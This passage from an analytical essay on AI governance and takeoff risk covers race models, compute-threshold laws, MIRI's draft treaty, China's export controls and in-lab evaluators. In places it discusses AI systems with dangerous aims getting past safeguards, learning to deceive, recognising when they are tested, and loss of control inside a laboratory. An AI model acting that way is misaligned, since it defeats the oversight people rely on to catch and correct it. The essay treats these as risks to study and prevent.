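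This reassurance is getting weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A made-up calculation shows what a jump in capability does to such reasoning. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of having dangerous aims, a 1 percent chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance of getting past its safeguards if it tries. If these are independent, the risk is

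0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%

Suppose a new method raises the middle figure to 90 percent. The risk becomes 4.5 percent, 90 times higher, even though the system's aims are no worse and the safeguards are the same. The safeguards would probably also fail more often against a stronger system. If the middle figure had instead risen through 3, 10 and 30 percent over successive generations, testers would have had several chances to notice the danger. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

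Outside review also takes time. METR published its two reviews of the August report about 14 and 16 weeks after the mid-July date they cover. If capability doubles every six months, a system becomes about 1.5 times as capable in 14 weeks, so a review would still describe it fairly well. In the fast case considered earlier, where capability doubles every two weeks, the system becomes 128 times as capable over the same period. METR also could not rely on evidence from after release if the developer kept the system private.

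Alignment researchers need to study systems that are capable enough to show a fault but too weak to do much harm with it. A simple agent that flips a block over to earn a reward meant for stacking it can't also conceal what it has done, so researchers learn little from it about systems that can. If progress is gradual, they can study crude attempts at deception before competent ones appear. If capabilities rise suddenly, they might have only a few weeks to study the systems in between.

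A new method would still have early versions. Byrnes allows up to two years between a system that seems irrelevant and one that is superintelligent, and researchers could use that time to study small agents. But somebody would have to take the method seriously before it did anything impressive. If a small team developed it, the only people able to study it might be the few who were busy trying to make it work.

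### The race to the precipice

Competition can lead developers to take risks knowingly. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes how, using a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. A large μ means that differences in capability matter a lot compared with safety effort.
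- Each team chooses a safety effort s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Full effort makes it perfectly safe.
- A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

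Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety effort s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Its own AI would then be safe with a probability just below s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, so it is tempted to undercut the leader when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which means when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety effort of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that.

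If the teams know only their own capabilities, each of n teams chooses an effort of c/(1 + e(n − 1)) in equilibrium. If they don't know any team's capability, including their own, each chooses μ/(ne). In both cases, effort is again capped at 1. The following example has two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5.

| What the teams know | Leader's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
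|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0% |
| their own capability | 0.8 | 20% |
| both capabilities | 0.4 | 60% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race has little reason to cut its safety effort. Reducing that effort from 1 to 0.9 makes it about 5 percentage points more likely to win. Because winning is worth about 0.5 more than losing, this adds roughly 0.025 to its expected payoff. But the cut also lowers its payoff by 0.1 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.05. If a follower knows that it is close behind, however, the same small cut might turn certain defeat into victory. The leader knows this too, so it has to cut its own safety effort to stay ahead.

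Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with the same μ and e, the average risk over all possible capabilities is 0 percent when they know nothing, 19 percent when each knows only its own capability, and 23 percent when both are known. But if μ is 1 instead of 2, the averages are 0, 56 and 42 percent. In that case, knowing both capabilities is less dangerous on average than knowing only one's own, because a team with a comfortable lead learns that it can be careful and still win.

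Having more teams usually increases the risk, because the best two are likely to be closer together. When μ is 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

The model assumes that full effort removes all the risk, which would be optimistic for an unfamiliar method. Suppose it removes only half. Every team's prospects then shrink by the same proportion at every level of effort, so the teams choose the same effort as before. In the example where both capabilities are known, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent, and even a leader that made the maximum effort would face a 50 percent chance.

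### Races that last longer

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single choice. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, instead models developers who repeatedly choose whether to take precautions and who copy whichever behaviour has been earning more. A developer that ignores precautions moves faster but risks a setback that erases its gains.

Suppose ignoring precautions makes work 1.5 times as fast, and almost all the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Developers as a group do better by being careful if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But a careless developer finishes before a careful one as long as it avoids a setback, so carelessness tends to spread if the risk is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, each developer's interest therefore conflicts with the group's.

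The conflict changes when the race is long and developers earn a good deal along the way. Han and colleagues found that society would benefit from more risk-taking in some of those conditions. A sudden method that seemed to put the final prize within reach would move developers towards the short race. However, the model fits ordinary accidents better than loss of control, because in the model a setback hurts only the careless developer.

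In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022), Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues extended a model of the race so that developers differed in how many others they influenced. When a few were much more influential than the rest, the conflict between private and common interests shrank considerably. Developers may therefore be hardest to keep careful when they compete as equals.

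### When a clear leader can be careful

A discovery that put one developer far ahead could have one advantage, which is less pressure to cut corners on safety. Today's leading laboratories are close rivals, and in Armstrong's model that is the most dangerous situation. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader has a 90 percent chance of disaster if its lead is 0.05, but can make the full safety effort if its lead is 0.5.

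A leading developer will sometimes give up commercial advantage for safety. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to selected partners for cyber defence. He thinks the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. But Anthropic did not delay its own use of the models, and loss of control could begin inside the company.

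The belief that only a leader can be careful can also make everyone race, because each laboratory that thinks it would use a lead responsibly has a reason to hurry until it gets one. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed among his complaints the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". He also objected that its revised safety policy had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, but said the policy change was necessary for flexibility.

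Whether the leader then slows down depends on how likely it thinks a rival is to overtake it. Suppose it believes its system has a 60 percent chance of being safe now and a 90 percent chance after six more months of work. It expects a rival's system to be safe half the time, and values a rival's safe success at half its own. If q is the chance that a rival overtakes it within six months, waiting is worth

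0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.25 × q

Going ahead now is worth 0.6, so waiting is better as long as q is below 46 percent.

In the earlier example of five rivals searching for the same idea, q was 12 percent if each would find it at a rate of 0.1 a year, 31 percent at 0.3, and 71 percent at 1. The finder would wait in the first two cases and hurry in the third. The third case might describe an idea behind a product that everyone can buy. A leader that wants time for safety therefore has a reason to keep its success secret, but secrecy also keeps outside experts from checking its work.

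The extra time also has to make the system safer. If six months of work raised the chance of safety from 60 to just 65 percent, the leader would wait only if q were below 12.5 percent. A lack of applicable safety methods matters most here, because a developer that doesn't know how to make a new kind of system safe gains little from a long lead.

Finally, the leader has to recognise the danger. If it thought its system had a 95 percent chance of being safe, even a delay that removed all the remaining risk would be worthwhile only if q were below about 7 percent. A developer whose system had risen from unimpressive to superhuman in a few months might never have seen it do anything alarming, and could easily be that confident. Fear of sabotage or a government takeover would also discourage delay, because either could end its lead even if no rival laboratory caught up.

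## What could be done before such a discovery

Before anyone discovers such an insight, governments and developers can act on the chips a discoverer would use, the research that might lead to the insight, and the people who would know about it. Nobody can regulate the insight itself at that stage. A measure that works on a company with a million chips may have no effect on a group of five people with ten chips.

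### Rules triggered by compute or revenue

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, regulate developers of the largest models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As Davis Polk explains, both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

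A small team would be far below both thresholds. Ten H100s would need about 400 years to perform 10^26 operations at the 40 percent of rated speed assumed earlier. Even the top of Carlsmith's range for 20 years of brain computation, 6 × 10^25 operations, is below 10^26.

A start-up with billions from investors could cross the compute threshold, but without a product it would have little revenue, so it would have only the lighter duties. New York's original law would have treated such a company as a large developer. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that version defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million on compute in total. California's legislators also narrowed their bill, in part by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a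 California Assembly analysis.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are large developers under both laws, but a system they built with a new method might not be a frontier model. If the method were 100 times as efficient, they could match a 10^27 FLOP training run with only 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 counts the compute of the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An existing LLM with the new method added would therefore count as a frontier model, while a system trained from scratch might not.

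California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. A takeoff lasting 20 weeks could begin and end between two reviews, even though a yearly review is frequent for legislation. Both laws also rely mainly on disclosure, so a developer that met every definition could keep training as long as it published and reported what the law required.

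Byrnes is pessimistic about this whole approach. He thinks general AI will come from researchers who play with toy models and post their results online. Once they find the method, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence. Knowing where the giant data centres are would then help only slightly. He thinks toy-model research is so unlikely to be regulated that discussing it is a waste of time. He also fears that campaigns against LLMs help the people he worries about most, because those people can say that they dislike LLMs too.

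A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group opposes more capable AI whatever method produces it. Another reader worried that limits on compute would push laboratories to look harder for efficient methods. That could well happen under a strict cap, though neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act caps compute.

The better reply to Byrnes is that his estimate of one gaming card applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, not to the first working version. Greenblatt suggested that the first version might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in both laws. If Greenblatt is right, only a rich developer could build it, and officials would have some time to act before the method became cheap.

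### Treaties that restrict research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants much stricter limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, perhaps for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 connected H100s outside a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

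How the state laws and the treaty would treat a finder depends on how much compute the method needs.

| Compute needed for training | State laws | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^20, Byrnes's bound with his hundredfold saving | below threshold | below threshold |
| 6 × 10^22, the same bound without the saving | below threshold | needs approval |
| 3 × 10^23, the rough lifetime estimate | below threshold | needs approval |
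| 6 × 10^25, the top of Carlsmith's range | below threshold | illegal |
| 3 × 10^26, Greenblatt's 1,000 lifetimes | above threshold | illegal |

In the second and third rows, a team with ten H100s would break the treaty if it didn't ask for approval, but inspectors might never find out.

Scher and colleagues accept that compute limits alone would not last. They assume the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after five years a result that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21, which 16 H100s could complete in three days. They also expect any new paradigm to need far less compute than deep learning, and write that "the agreement would not be robust to their success".

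Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research too. It covers work that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to build it, as well as work on better AI chips and ways of training across many small, scattered clusters. An international office would decide which of this research could continue under monitoring and which would be prohibited. Member states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

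### The problem of defining a dangerous idea

The transformer is a good test of such a rule. Vaswani and his colleagues tried it mainly on translation, so an official applying Article VIII in 2017 might well have classified their work as research on a particular application, a kind of research the draft encourages.

A treaty could instead define restricted research by its results. An earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines an algorithmic improvement as an advance that reduces the compute, data or time a system needs, among other things. The transformer would have met that definition, but researchers usually can't tell whether an idea saves compute until they run the experiment. A reader of MIRI's draft suggested banning any system that still works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. This comes closer to measuring generality,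 but somebody would again have to build the system first. One of the drafters replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

A broader ban would be easier to apply because officials would not have to guess which ideas were promising. The version of *Article VIII* on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. But such a ban would cover a lot of harmless work, and it might miss the algorithm Byrnes expects if that counts as machine learning.

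Governments have restricted ideas before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. But someone who learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, and a method that runs on ten ordinary chips would have no such barrier. American export controls on cryptography are a closer comparison. The government classified strong encryption as a military item until 1996, but it spread anyway, and Byrnes notes that courts found restrictions on publishing an algorithm unconstitutional.

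### Whether inspectors could enforce a ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and help prevent violations. Scher regards a cluster of eight H100s, enough to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's study, as "effectively undetectable". He relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover hidden projects, and governments could pay the whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards may work less well against a team of five, which has few potential informants, all of whom may be friends.

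Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a small team if its method needed a large final training run. Under the treaty, they would know about the big data centres and could check the code of every training run there for unfamiliar methods. Even if a team found the idea on hidden chips, it could not scale it up unnoticed. These checks would not catch a team whose method needed only hidden chips.

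A ban could still work by discouraging people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, because most researchers want legal jobs and most investors want legal investments. If discoveries came in proportion to effort, an idea ten years away would become 100 to 1,000 years away. He calls the guess speculative, and those who continued would include the people least willing to stop, perhaps in secret government projects. AI could also weaken the ban's effect, because once it can do the research, a secret project will need chips but not experts.

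A ban would be much easier to enforce in the large-lab case. Governments know where the laboratories are, and a laboratory could hardly hide a large programme from all its staff. The main difficulty there is political. Scher and colleagues say the will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with measures that build trust.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government published draft rules that would require a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture design or training techniques of leading AI models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would qualify if it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked in the global top ten on public evaluations. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports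 a further condition, that the developer trained the model on data the government considers important.

No Chinese model released by October 20 had reached 10^26 FLOP. The ranking test could apply to a much smaller model, because training efficiency is one of its measures. It is the only threshold discussed here that an unusually efficient method might meet without much compute, but someone would first have to test the model publicly.

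China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A Chinese academic who published the missing idea would put it beyond the controls. But if a small company kept the idea secret, a sale to a foreign buyer would count as an export. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. Under the draft, they could block a similar sale through export licensing.

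The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But an export licence determines who receives a technology, and does little to make its developer more careful. If a large Chinese laboratory found the method, the controls would help it protect its lead over foreign rivals. The consultation ended on November 15, and the controls were still a proposal in early December, though exporters already have to register the listed technologies.

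### Secrecy, openness and spending a lead

If a developer that discovers such a method publishes it, outsiders can look for faults and no single group has the method alone. But the developer also gives up its lead, and careless and malicious people get the method too. The danger depends on how much compute the method needs. Only a few companies can use a method that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but thousands of groups can use one that needs ten H100s, which would cost about $240,000 a year to rent at October's price. In the second case, one group stopping would do little for safety, because the others would go on.

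Byrnes sees no good choice between openness and secrecy. He thinks takeoff would be even faster if it became known how the new AI worked, but secrecy would rule out public evaluations and most alignment research.

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt collapsed. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists began to withhold results, including Enrico Fermi's measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong the next year and chose heavy water, which was very scarce. This probably slowed them down. Withholding even one result can therefore delay a rival, but one group's refusal can ruin a voluntary agreement.

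If the finder keeps its method secret, it can use its lead to pause and make its system safer, testing and repairing it before making it more capable. In the earlier example of fast growth, the finder has a six-month lead, so it can spend up to 26 weeks on safety without losing first place. That is 2.6 weeks for each of ten doublings. METR's two latest reviews of Anthropic appeared 14 and 16 weeks after the date they covered, so the finder would have time for one such review but not two in a row.

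Besides time, the finder needs safety methods that work on the new system and a rough estimate of how far behind its rivals are. Without that estimate, it will stop too late or not at all. Its leaders have to forgo profit and power while they wait, and every week of waiting gives spies and departing employees another chance to end the lead. Byrnes expects even an excellent effort of this kind to slow takeoff by months at best. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years.

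A small team would probably lack a large laboratory's security staff, testers and some knowledge of its rivals. MIRI's draft treaty would help here by having each country set up a secure channel through which researchers could report a dangerous discovery they had made by accident. Governments could set up these channels without adopting the rest of the treaty. At present, an academic who came across the missing idea would have no obvious place to take it except a journal, an investor or a large laboratory.

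### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders can help a developer use its lead only if they know about the discovery. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works inside OpenAI within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

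These evaluators would have a good chance of noticing a breakthrough once it had produced a strong model. Scher suggests looking for gains in capability that a developer's known compute and methods can't explain. But such a gain would only be a reason to investigate, because nobody can accurately predict what a training run should achieve, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

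The evaluators would be less likely to notice the idea early on. A few researchers testing it on ten chips would use less than one hundred-thousandth of Anthropic's compute. If managers realised how valuable the idea was, they might restrict knowledge of the project even among their own staff. Six people with broad access might still hear about it from colleagues, but evaluators with a fixed scope, as at OpenAI, might have no right to ask about it.

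It is also unclear what the evaluators could do next. If they publicly reported that Anthropic had found a new method, every rival would learn that the method existed, which is often the most useful hint, so Anthropic could reasonably ask to redact the report. A confidential report to a government would protect the lead better, and two laboratories have already told the American government about secret discoveries in cryptography. But the evaluators' access depends on agreements with the companies they are watching. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978 and can order a plant to shut down.

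None of this would help with a small team, because it has no evaluators in its office. SB 53 protects whistleblowers only at companies that develop frontier models, so an employee of a team below the compute threshold could not rely on it.

### Helping the leader

If other developers helped the finder instead of racing it, the finder would have more time. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

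OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success for the promise to apply, and it has a strong commercial reason to decide that no rival is. A secret breakthrough could not trigger the promise, so the finder would have to reveal its success to OpenAI, a competitor, before knowing whether OpenAI would keep its word.

One company's help would add little time if others kept searching. In the earlier example of five rivals that each find the idea at a rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait for the first is 24 months. If one of them stopped searching, it would be 30 months. Most of the leading developers would have to join before the finder could stop worrying about being overtaken. Byrnes suggests that governments announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, which would remove one excuse for not doing so.

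For a small team, help from a large laboratory could be more dangerous than competition. The team would gain security and experienced testers, but the laboratory could run the method on a million chips. Whether this made the world safer would depend on what they had agreed about testing before the team explained its method.

A joint international project would go further by giving several governments a share in the result and a say in how fast to proceed. Scher and colleagues mention a development project under worldwide monitoring as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. Countries would also have less reason to sabotage a project they belonged to.

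The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. A government whose developer was far ahead in AI would face the same suspicion, so countries would find it easier to agree before anyone had such a lead. A joint project would also be easier to sustain if the method needed large data centres, because members could monitor one another's chips. If the method needed only ten H100s, any member could copy it and continue alone.

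### Alignment research on methods nobody has built

Safety research is the one measure that could help whoever makes the discovery, even if nobody else knows about the discovery. Byrnes argues that researchers should work out how to control and test a new kind of AI while it still looks irrelevant, because there may be very little time afterwards. He doesn't expect the new AI to do this work for them. He thinks that by the time it could contribute much to alignment research, it could build a superintelligence more easily than it could make one safe.

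Researchers can't test safety methods on a system that doesn't exist, and they may prepare for the wrong one. Byrnes proposes studying how the brain produces social instincts, so that developers could build something similar into a brain-like system. If he is wrong about the method, much of this work may be useless, though better sandboxes would help with almost any system.

Studying the brain could also bring the dangerous discovery closer. That risk is smaller for research on social instincts than for research on how the cortex learns. If Byrnes is right that the two are largely separate, researchers can make progress on social instincts without publishing much about how the cortex learns.

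A large laboratory has staff who would know this research and could apply it. A small team might never have read it, so the results would need to be public and simple enough for a few people to use in a hurry.
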